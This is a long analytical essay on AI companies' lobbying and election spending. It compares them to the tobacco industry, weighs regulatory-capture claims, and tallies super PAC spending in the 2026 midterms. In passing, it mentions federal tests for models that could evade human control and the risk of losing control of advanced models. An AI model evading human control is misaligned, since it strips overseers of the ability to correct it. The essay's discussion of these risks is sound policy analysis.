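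The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the argument, that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small firms and conflicting rules add to those costs. But legislators can also deal with that by exempting small firms, as Colorado's original law partly did. The argument also doesn't settle how strict national rules should be. Critics dispute that there is much of a patchwork. *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), a reply from the Alliance for Secure AI published in Fortune, argues that the states which have acted are in practice building a common national standard.

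### Lobbying and election spending are lawful, and both sides do them

Leading the Future and Public First each support candidates from both parties. Fox News reported that Leading the Future spent more than $1 million on a Democrat in Illinois and $1.4 million on four Republicans in Texas in the 2026 primaries. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that each network runs one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, and that Public First outspent Leading the Future in the most expensive contest, a Democratic primary in New York. If super PAC spending proves that a company is following the tobacco playbook, then Anthropic, which funds Public First, is following it too.

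The ordinary-politics view is a good objection to treating the spending itself as wrong. But a tactic can be legal and still belong to the playbook. Most of what tobacco companies did in legislatures was legal, including lobbying Congress over warning labels and donating to candidates. By that standard, Public First's donors are using playbook tactics too, and lobbying and donations alone are weak evidence of bad faith by either network.

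### AI has large benefits and no settled harm like smoking

Free-market writers say that AI is nothing like cigarettes, which are one kind of product and kill people who use them as the maker intends. The James Madison Institute calls AI a general-purpose technology whose risks depend on where people use it. On this view, a model that helps radiologists read scans raises different questions from one that writes social media posts, and the two should not be regulated under the same rules.

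On this view, governments should punish harmful uses of AI and leave its development mostly alone. Andreessen Horowitz's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* (December 2025), which makes nine proposals to Congress, argues that fraud committed with AI is still fraud and that lawmakers should add new rules only where evidence shows a gap in existing ones. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) praises the White House's legislative framework because it deals with "harms rather than speculative risks". Supporters add that delay also harms people. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Frazier warned that Americans will lose some of AI's benefits if state laws stall it.

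They have less evidence for the size of those benefits. Crenshaw and Richards report that 82% of small businesses using AI took on more staff in the previous year, but growing businesses may be more likely to adopt AI. Their contrast between AI and smoking is much stronger. By 1964 the Surgeon General could cite a body of studies linking cigarettes to a specific disease. The case against AI covers many different harms, some of which have not happened and may never.

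Not everyone on the free-market side dismisses those harms. Ball (2025), writing at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, grants in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that researchers do not fully understand the most advanced systems or how to control them. Ball proposes that the government license private bodies to certify developers who volunteer for oversight. In return, those developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. The bargain resembles the Climate Leadership Council's offer of a carbon price in exchange for immunity, although Ball proposed it as an independent scholar, not for a company.

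The lack of a settled harm is weaker as a defence of the companies' conduct. Cigarette makers were dishonest because they called the danger of smoking an "open question" while knowing it was real, and public evidence about AI cannot show what AI companies know. Fossil fuels are also a closer comparison than tobacco because, like AI, they are widely useful. They heat homes and power most transport, yet oil and coal companies still misled people about the climate.

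Large benefits also don't settle who should write the rules. The Fortune article that used PerceptIn's figures cites aviation safety and drug approvals as models for a national AI standard. Aircraft and medicines are very useful, and a federal agency must approve both before companies can sell them. The White House framework, by contrast, opposes creating any new federal body to make rules for AI.

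### The critics are organised and well funded

At the launch of Leading the Future, Moffatt and Vlasto described "a vast force" trying to slow down AI, according to Fortune (2025). Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that two months later they promised to challenge misinformation from "ideological groups". By their account, the network is responding to a campaign that was already under way.

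The critics are organised too. Anthropic has funded Public First, and in April 2026 several advocacy organisations jointly urged a group of Democrats to refuse Leading the Future's support, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Sacks goes further and accuses Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators.

Anthropic, a leading AI developer, is funding a campaign for stronger safeguards, which makes it hard to describe the AI industry as a single conspiracy. This differs from the tobacco history, in which the cigarette companies agreed that none of them would depart from their shared position on health.

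The ordinary-politics view is less informative about Leading the Future. Oil companies also faced organised opponents, such as 350.org and several state attorneys general. The critics' funding may be a reason to examine their claims more carefully, but it cannot show that those claims are wrong.

### What this view predicts

If the campaign is ordinary politics, its backers should be open about who they are and what they want, whereas more concealment would suggest that AI companies are following tobacco's course. Leading the Future's record is mixed. It published its aims and named major donors, but it announced that it would work partly through advocacy nonprofits. One of these, Build American AI, planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising between October 2025 and the following spring. Its connection to Leading the Future is public, so it isn't a full front group, but voters who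 see its advertisements may not be able to find out who paid for them. Voluntarily publishing the nonprofits' donors would be much better evidence of openness than complying with super PAC rules.

The backers should also accept a binding federal standard, since they say that they object to fifty sets of rules and not to rules as such. Leading the Future says its candidates will pass a "strong and smart national regulatory framework", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz has gone further and described one. Its roadmap would require AI services to give parents controls over their children's use and to have procedures for users who talk of suicide. Developers of the more powerful models would have to disclose five things:

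- who built the model
- when they released it, and the period its training data covers
- its intended uses, and the kinds of input and output it handles
- the languages it supports
- its terms of service or licence

These rules would be binding, but they would require little disclosure. For catastrophic risks, the roadmap suggests that a federal office test models for abilities such as helping with biological attacks or evading human control. It does not propose requiring developers to submit their models or fix problems the tests find. Andreessen Horowitz was also a partner in the American Innovators Network's *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation*, a campaign to suspend state rules before Congress had agreed on a replacement.

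In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would set national rules (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Many members of the incoming Congress want heavier regulation, but Trump could veto any bill, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees this as a chance for a light-touch law. If the ordinary-politics view is right, Leading the Future and its donors should support a federal bill that gives developers enforceable safety duties, even one stricter than they would have written. If they are following the tobacco industry's course, they will praise a national standard in general but fight each bill that contains such duties. Support for a bill that does little except override state laws would fit either view.

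## The view that AI companies gain from alarm rather than denial

On 30 November 2026, leaders of three major AI companies publicly backed limits on the technology they build. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline for federal AI legislation. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before each new step. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) points out that most businesses have fought such limits. Yet Brockman is also a major donor to Leading the Future, which favours light rules.

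Some people think tobacco is the wrong model for AI companies. Cigarette companies denied that their product was dangerous, whereas they believe AI companies profit from alarm about AI. Critics of the industry say this alarm helps companies escape regulation, but opponents of regulation say it helps the largest companies obtain rules that their rivals can't afford to follow.

### Distant dangers and present harms

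Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes the critics' case for AlgorithmWatch, a group that follows automated decision-making in Europe. He contrasts AI executives with the tobacco executives at the Plaza Hotel, who responded to bad news by asking for more research. Even the nuclear power industry, he writes, always played down the risk of catastrophe. He describes a process with four steps:

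1. Officials plan rules on documented problems, such as discrimination and deepfakes, that would cost AI companies money.
2. Executives warn that AI could one day wipe out civilisation.
3. Politicians and journalists turn to that danger, and the documented problems look small beside it.
4. The companies present themselves as the only people who can control such systems, and officials accept voluntary rules and weaken binding ones.

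Kayser-Bril's main example is the EU's AI Act. A 2021 European Commission document on AI risks did not mention the collapse of society. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter about the risk of extinction from AI, and that September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated its words. Moments later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Within months, according to Kayser-Bril, she was pushing to weaken much of the Act.

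The order of events fits Kayser-Bril's account, but it doesn't show that the warnings caused the change or that executives intended it. He doubts there was a secret meeting and thinks executives probably just saw that the story worked. He has nothing like the Hill & Knowlton memos to show what they were thinking. His best evidence about motive is that Elon Musk and other executives signed a March 2023 letter calling for a moratorium on new language models, and none of them stopped. That looks hypocritical, though the letter asked every developer to pause, and a company that stopped alone would have fallen behind.

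*AI Safety* (2024) looks for the same shift in the wording of the Act. In the April 2021 draft, "safety" usually meant the safety of people and appeared near words such as "health" and "fundamental rights". By December 2023, the paper argues, the word referred more to the safety of AI systems, and protecting people had arguably become secondary. But wording is a weak guide to what a law requires. The final Act still regulates AI in hiring and other sensitive uses. It also adds duties for general-purpose models that were not in the 2021 draft, and these fall mainly on companies whose executives had given the warnings.

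The Act's code of practice fits the critics' theory better. Its human rights protections became optional, as Birhane and colleagues recount, while developers of the most capable models must still assess the risk of losing control of them. But Birhane and colleagues blame this on lobbying, which companies can do without raising alarm.

Other critics think the more familiar claim that "regulation stifles innovation" has done the damage. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes a fast and aggressive campaign to portray AI rules as needless bureaucracy, alongside a complete reversal of federal policy in the United States. The same claim was the most common justification in the news articles that Birhane and colleagues coded. Alarm may have changed which harms officials discuss, but Kayser-Bril goes too far in calling it the industry's most successful strategy.

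### Baptists and bootleggers

Opponents of regulation rely on an idea the economist Bruce Yandle described in 1983. He observed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, made money from them because legal shops had to close for the day. The two groups didn't have to cooperate.

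In the AI version of the "Baptists and bootleggers" theory, people who sincerely fear disaster are the Baptists and large AI companies are the bootleggers. Marc Andreessen, now one of the investors behind Leading the Future, drew this comparison in a 2023 essay. Econlib's *Beware Calls for AI Regulation* gives the economic reasoning. A company can keep its profits high by constantly improving its product, which is expensive, or by getting the government to keep competitors out. OpenAI has to earn returns for investors, so it is tempted to seek government protection.

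Vice President JD Vance suggested in Paris in February 2025 that AI companies which ask for regulation might want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. That October, David Sacks made a similar accusation against Anthropic after its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and admitting to being "deeply afraid" of where it was heading. Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt startups, according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's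 AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) illustrates capture with the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airline in forty years. The United States has no comparable AI regulator, so Sacks is really accusing Anthropic of trying to shape the rules before they exist. *AI is hardly the first industry where the big guys demanded regulation* (Carney, 2026), a September column in the Washington Examiner, rejects the common belief that big business always wants the government to leave it alone. *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026), published a week later, argues that large companies don't need to capture regulations they created, and calls the result "regulatory robbery" instead.

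Tobacco's later history also includes a company backing regulation it stood to gain from. In 2009 Altria supported the law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power over cigarettes. Its smaller rivals opposed the law, complaining that limits on advertising would protect the lead of Altria's Marlboro brand. By then Altria had publicly accepted that smoking causes disease. An industry leader's support for regulation therefore fits the tobacco record as a whole, though not the decades of denial that most people mean by the playbook.

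### Amodei's plan and its critics

The capture argument is easiest to test on a detailed proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and wider control over the pace of development. Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training or releases. Amodei rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

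Sacks again called the plan regulatory capture, arguing that it imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reported that in September Sacks had also asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. Amodei answers in the new essay that only a law can make every company comply.

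The response elsewhere was mixed. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative magazine National Review, describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the danger is greater than Amodei admits. He supports the plan to let states go further than the federal rules and to leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. But he considers Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate" and objects that its attempt to lead by example also speeds up the race.

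Dave Karpf favours regulation but doesn't trust Amodei to design it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) answered Amodei's first essay on the subject that September by noting that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. In a newsletter the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) added that bank inspectors have an effect only because the state can punish banks, while the evaluators Anthropic had compared them to have no such power behind them. The November plan partly answers that objection because it would write evaluators and risk assessments into law.

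Kayser-Bril's theory predicts that warnings will lead to weak or voluntary rules, while Sacks's predicts strict rules that keep small firms out. The outcome so far is closer to Kayser-Bril's prediction. On 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and by early December Congress had passed no new law, VandeHei and Allen report. But Amodei was asking for a binding law while Sacks was arguing against one, so alarm is a poor explanation for why Congress had not passed one.

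### What the warnings cost

Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to act on its principles. He says it recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed training its next model by six weeks. These delays were real sacrifices if rivals kept going, but only Anthropic knows how much it lost and whether safety was the only reason. Mowshowitz judges that the company sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it stands to lose by it.

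Some of the harm that AI companies suffer from raising alarm is easier to see from outside. Clark's essay drew a public attack from the White House. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that the investor Gavin Baker complained in August 2026 that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and feeding opposition to data centres. In June the administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* (2026), an opinion article, blames the company's own advocacy for such controls, which also affected OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Anthropic's opponents accuse it both of warning for profit and of damaging the whole industry, itself included. Both complaints may be fair, since a selfish strategy can fail, but the second makes it harder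 to believe that AI companies gain much from alarm.

Warnings may still help a company with investors, who could take claims that a product is dangerous as evidence that it is powerful. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that one of Anthropic's warnings came days after it filed confidentially to sell shares. Two months earlier, Anthropic had withheld a model called Mythos, saying it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. The timing suggests a financial motive, but Anthropic warns often enough that some warnings will fall near important financial dates by coincidence.

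Many people who give similar warnings have no AI company to promote. Yoshua Bengio, a computer science professor, signed the May 2023 letter on the risk of extinction from AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that Anthropic has understated the risks. Amodei worked on AI safety in 2016, years before Anthropic existed, so he probably didn't invent his concern to protect the company.

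None of this rules out the bootlegger theory, which requires sincere believers. One person can also be both a sincere believer and someone who stands to gain, because people who run companies find it easy to believe in policies that would help them. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but still thinks it conflicts with his interests, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

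### Rules that bind the speaker

A company's proposals are easier to observe than its motives. One that uses fear to shut out rivals can be expected to favour rules that cost those rivals more than itself. Kahn reports that Amodei says Anthropic tries "very hard" to do the opposite, by proposing exemptions for firms with low revenue or small training budgets. The table sorts Amodei's main proposals by who would probably bear the cost.

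| Proposal | Cost to Anthropic | Effect on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Exemptions for small developers | Anthropic must follow rules that small firms escape | Small firms gain |
| Evaluators inside AI companies | Low, since it already works with some | Other leading companies must do the same |
| A wait before a new model helps build the next | Slower progress | Other leading companies slow down too, so the leader may stay ahead |
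| Full liability for careless harm | Exposure to lawsuits | The same for every developer |
| Export controls on chips for China | Little | Chinese developers lose computing power |

The exemptions and the liability rule are hard to explain as regulatory capture. The liability rule also differs clearly from what tobacco and fossil fuel companies wanted, which was protection from lawsuits. Export controls and the waiting period are easier to explain as capture, although each has a plausible safety purpose.

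Even the exemptions for smaller companies may not last. Anthropic's June 2026 framework would at first cover developers based on how much computing power they use. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that it would later cover them based on what their models can do, because dangerous models will probably become cheaper to train. The rules would then reach smaller companies. Safety advocates have a serious argument for that, since anyone can download some small models and strip out their safeguards. A large company that feared new competitors would also want it. Looking at who bears the cost of a rule can therefore weaken a suspicion of capture, but it can't settle the matter when sincere and selfish advocates would ask for the same rule.

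Companies' private statements also help test this view. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI executives privately warned officials in Washington that Chinese firms were copying American models. Some people there were already talking about banning open models, which anyone can download and run. Such a ban would remove cheap competition for both companies. The account does not show that either company asked for one, and Amodei has publicly said he wants rules that "leave room" for open models. Lobbying records showing that Anthropic pressed for a ban would be strong evidence for Sacks's view. It would count against his view if the records showed that the company kept supporting a bill after legislators had made it harsher on Anthropic and easier on its rivals.

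## Whether election money bought influence

Elections are a more public test of AI money's influence than lobbying, because super PACs have to report what they spend on each candidate and voters decide who wins. The 2026 midterms were the first large test, and they went poorly for the donors. The candidate AI super PACs spent most to elect lost a primary in New York, and the candidate Leading the Future spent most to elect lost a Senate race in South Carolina. But some of this spending may have aimed to frighten other politicians, which could work even when the candidate loses.

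### The Fairshake model

Leading the Future copied the campaign of Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC network, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a profile in a spending database run by the technology writer Molly White. Fairshake built up a very large fund and used some of it to help friendly candidates in both parties and some to punish candidates who wanted stricter crypto rules.

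The crypto industry's best-known target was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio. Crypto super PACs spent $40.1 million on his race in 2024, and he lost. Fairshake, one of those super PACs, soon claimed credit. Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, said "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". That year crypto groups also spent about $10 million to help each of two Democrats win Senate seats, so politicians in either party could expect to be rewarded or punished.

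The advertisements were about other things, and in crucial battleground races they avoided mentioning crypto altogether, as Fortune (2024) pointed out. Voters heard ordinary attacks and praise, and only politicians and their staff needed to know who was paying and why.

### Leading the Future's donors

Leading the Future's lead committee raises most of the money and passes it to two others: Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. A fourth committee, Building the Future, began advertising in mid-October 2026 for candidates who favour data centres.

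Four people gave more than 90% of the disclosed money. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in August 2025 and another $12.5 million in February 2026. Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million in September 2025.

Leading the Future has consistently announced larger sums than it has reported to the Federal Election Commission. It launched with a promise of more than $100 million, but it and its affiliates had raised $50.8 million by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). In April 2026 it announced a total of more than $140 million, but Axios found that its lead committee had reported only another $25 million for the first quarter. Citation Needed counts $80.8 million for the whole election cycle.

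The announced figures may include income that the affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, doesn't have to disclose. They may also include promises, such as a second $25 million from the Brockmans that never arrived. Whatever the reason, a large announced figure suits the Fairshake method, because politicians have more to fear if they believe $140 million is available than if they know the lower total in the filings.

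The network spent $37.3 million on 50 federal races. About half of the money supported Republicans, and just over a quarter supported Democrats. The remaining $8.2 million went to attacks, almost all of them on Alex Bores, a New York Democrat. The network also funded a committee backing Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, where politicians are fighting over AI rules, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026).

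### Public First's donors

Public First started a few months after Leading the Future, to counter it. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while large sums flowed to groups that oppose AI regulation. The nonprofit wants states to keep their power to regulate AI and whistleblowers at AI companies to have legal protection. It would also require developers of advanced AI to tell the authorities in advance what they are doing.

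Anthropic presents its gift as a response to Leading the Future. Adam Kovacevich, who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, instead sees Leading the Future as a direct answer to Anthropic's earlier support for state AI laws (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Both accounts can be true, and each side has a reason to describe its own spending as defensive.

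Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* describes three super PACs tied to the nonprofit: the bipartisan Public First PAC, Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans. Dario Amodei gave $1 million. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million, so some OpenAI staff were funding opponents of their company president's super PAC.

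*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for the news site The Intercept (Sledge, 2026), reports that Anthropic gave the nonprofit millions of dollars on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. Yet in the second quarter of 2026, the nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which was spending heavily in a New York primary. This didn't breach the condition if the money came from other donors, or if the condition covered only some of Anthropic's gifts. Outsiders can't check whether either is true because the nonprofit is a dark money group.

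The condition also limits election spending less than it seems to, because Anthropic's money could pay for the nonprofit's staff and issue advertising and free other donors' money for elections. Public First discloses less about its donors than Leading the Future's super PACs, whose filings name the people behind nearly all of their income. Anthropic did announce its gift, though the law did not require it to.

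### Reconciling the totals

Published totals for AI election money range from under $40 million to more than $180 million, mainly because they measure different things. The highest, from Campaign Legal Center, counts gifts to nonprofits as well as super PACs, including money the groups had not yet spent. Chenoweth (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, reports that $107 million had been raised by mid-August, about half of which had gone into federal races.

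The most useful figure for the whole campaign is the $79 million that AI super PACs had spent across 68 House and Senate seats by 3 November (White, 2026, *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*). Transformer's tracker lists $72.3 million for what should be roughly the same spending (Gil, 2026, *AI and Crypto’s Election Spending Spree Backfired Spectacularly*). The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) covers only the two main networks, and its count stops a few days before the vote.

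| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than $140 million | Leading the Future's own announcement, in April, of money raised | Axios |
| $107 million | Money raised by AI-focused super PACs by mid-August | Chenoweth |
| $80.8 million | Money raised by Leading the Future's super PACs over the cycle | Citation Needed |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on congressional races by 3 November | White |
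| $72.3 million | Transformer's count of AI super PAC spending | Gil |
| $59.2 million | Spending by the two main networks by late October | The Intercept |
| $37.3 million | Spending by Leading the Future alone on federal candidates | Citation Needed |

Transformer attributes nearly $28 million to groups that want fewer AI rules, well below White's figure for Leading the Future alone. This discrepancy is harder to explain, but the two trackers may have updated at different times or sorted some committees differently. By either count, the groups that want fewer rules did not clearly outspend everyone else on candidates, although they raised much more than Public First did.

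White also found that $50.2 million of the $79 million benefited Democrats. Roughly half of that went into a single primary in which both sides were fighting over Democratic candidates, so the total doesn't mean that AI donors prefer the party.

### The fight over Alex Bores

Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. He then ran for an open congressional seat in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Rogelberg reports that other groups that favour safeguards raised the total on his side to about $19 million, bringing spending on the whole contest to $27 million. Sledge gives a lower figure for the two networks, $21.3 million.

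Some of the advertisements against Bores had little to do with AI safety. They attacked his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the federal immigration agency. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, backs Leading the Future. The ads followed Fairshake's practice of attacking an opponent on whatever would hurt most with local voters.

AI super PACs advertised in much the same way elsewhere. The Texas Tribune found that most of their advertisements in Texas did not explicitly mention AI. American Mission promoted Chris Gober, a Republican, as a "MAGA warrior", and touched on technology only by citing his support for investment to "defeat China". Both networks also used names that hide their interest in AI. A voter who saw an advertisement from Jobs and Democracy PAC would have had to look up its filings to learn that the PAC was concerned with AI, and would then have found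 a nonprofit among its main donors.

Bores lost on 23 June to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher, who took 39% of the vote. Factors unrelated to Leading the Future could plausibly explain the loss. Lasher was the favourite and had a $10 million contribution from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. AI was also a minor issue for most voters. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, it ranked 29th of 39 issues, though its importance had risen faster than any other issue's.

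The winner's views on AI make the result even harder to interpret. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. On election night he told both AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". If Leading the Future wanted to keep a supporter of strict AI rules out of that seat, it failed. Public First also failed to show that it could elect a champion of AI safety.

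Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety, argues that the attack helped Bores. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin also took Leading the Future's silence about Bores's defeat as a sign that the group knew it had not caused it. The rise in the polls may well be real, but Bores also benefited from up to $19 million in supportive spending, and the effect of that money can't be separated from the effect of a backlash using one race.

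Kovacevich suggests that the spending was partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted to show that anyone who pushes AI rules without the industry's agreement becomes a target, and Public First wanted to show that such a person will have support. On this reading, it hardly matters who won. A state legislator considering an AI bill would have learned that opponents might spend $8 million attacking them, but also that supporters might spend twice as much defending them.

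### November 2026

After the New York race, both networks spent much less. They put $50.7 million into the primaries but only $8.5 million into the general election by late October, and just 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races. Sledge and the campaign finance experts he interviewed think the donors had realised how unpopular AI had become, as polls showed strong opposition to data centres.

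Leading the Future made one large exception, backing Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Stan puts the group's spending on Graham at $4.8 million. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported nearly $4.1 million the morning after the vote, and White's database now lists $5.2 million. The figure probably rose because spending in the last days before a vote reaches such databases late.

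A super PAC for Senate Republicans also spent $13 million trying to defeat Andrews, so Leading the Future accounted for less than half of the outside spending on Graham's side.

Results elsewhere were mixed for both networks:

- In North Carolina's 1st District, Leading the Future had spent $509,000 on the Republican Laurie Buckhout in her primary. She lost in November after the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC backed by tech workers who want stronger AI rules, spent $612,000 against her.
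- In Colorado's 8th District, Public First spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, who lost.
- In Alabama's 2nd District, Public First spent $960,000 helping the Republican Rhett Marques through his primary, and he lost the general election.

White's widely repeated finding that most of the money in competitive races went to losers does not measure how badly AI donors did, because it combines crypto and AI spending. The two industries spent $74.7 million on the losing side of the competitive races called by the next morning, but about $64 million of this was crypto money in one Ohio race, where Brown was running to return to the Senate.

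Most of Leading the Future's general election money, about $10 million by Stan's account, went to seats that its candidates were almost certain to win. That spending was unlikely to change who won, so it probably had another purpose. White thinks crypto and AI groups spend this way to reward loyalty and improve their win rates. Sledge suggests that Leading the Future may want a few allies in Congress, because a handful of members can be enough to stop a bill.

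Money could matter more in the primaries for safe seats. If a district reliably elects Republicans, the winner of the Republican primary will probably hold the seat for years, and few people vote in that primary. American Mission concentrated on such primaries in Texas, where several members of Congress were retiring. It spent about $747,000 on Gober, and paid for nearly half of all the advertising on his behalf. It also spent about $511,000 on Jessica Steinmann. Both won their nominations. These races are where AI money is most likely to have changed who sits in Congress, and they drew far less attention than the race in Manhattan.

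### Brockman and Altman step back

Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million in all. In February 2026 it told the *New York Times* to expect the second half within weeks, but the money had not come by the end of June. According to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), Brockman wrote to OpenAI's staff that month that he had "no plans to donate more at this time" and felt terrible that the super PAC had become such a distraction for them. The message became public only at the end of September.

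Ten days before Brockman wrote it, OpenAI had said that no outside political group spoke for the company. Brockman had always said he gave in a personal capacity, but some employees saw the gift as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation. In July, a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance. In October, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

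Brockman changed his mind months before the November general election, so poor results there can't have been the reason. His message suggests trouble inside the company. The Guardrails Alliance says pressure from inside and outside OpenAI caused the reversal, though it has an interest in saying so. Andreessen and Horowitz have not made a similar retreat, and Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million, enough to remain a threat to individual politicians.

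### Wins, losses and fear

A win rate is very weak evidence of influence, because a group can raise it by giving to candidates who are already likely to win. Fairshake boasted that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026, about 92%. But White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, grouped the races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, little better than chance.

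Losses are also weak evidence of whether the money had an effect. Democrats took both houses of Congress in November, and this shift affected candidates backed by AI money as it did others. In the closest races, most Republicans supported by either AI network lost, including some whom Public First had supported because they favoured safeguards. Graham might have lost by more without the $4.8 million. To measure the money's effect, researchers would have to compare similar candidates who did and did not receive it, which is difficult because super PACs choose their candidates carefully.

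Deterrence is the hardest effect to observe, because a legislator who quietly drops an AI bill leaves no record of the reason. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, a research institute at New York University, told the Texas Tribune that policymakers will probably at least listen to an industry that has spent heavily, and that they "may be afraid" of angering it. That is plausible, and Fairshake was designed to have this effect.

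The crypto industry's experience after 2024 offers some evidence that election money bought influence. Congress passed the Genius Act, one of the industry's top priorities, the year after Brown's defeat, and some Democrats voted for it. However, Republicans had just taken control of Congress and the White House, and many of them already favoured crypto. Fear of Fairshake may have won the bill some votes, but it might well have passed without them.

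For AI, most of the visible evidence so far suggests that election money did not buy influence. Lasher promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores. In Utah, the White House had pressed Republican state legislator Doug Fiefia to drop an AI transparency bill. He campaigned openly against AI super PAC money and won a state Senate race. Sledge noticed that general-election candidates were competing to appear more supportive of AI safety. But this evidence comes only from people who chose to speak up, so it would not include anyone Leading the Future had frightened into silence.

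Election spending can also become less intimidating once a candidate wins despite it. Brown overcame the crypto industry's $64 million and will return to the Senate. Political Wire's *Crypto Faces a Blue Wave Reckoning* (2026) quotes a Politico report that crypto lobbyists are now meeting "a wall of resentment" as they try to repair relations with Democrats. Leading the Future has made fewer enemies because it spent heavily against only one Democrat, who lost. The next Congress will provide better evidence of the group's influence than the election did, because it will show whether members who received its money, or who fear attracting its attention, vote against AI rules they previously supported.

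### Tobacco and oil contributions

Tobacco and oil companies also gave money to politicians, and researchers have studied whether these contributions correlated with votes. *Where There's Smoke There's Money* (Luke and Krauss, 2004) compared tobacco contributions with votes in Congress on tobacco bills between 1997 and 2000. Members who had received more tobacco money sided with the industry more often, even after controlling for party.

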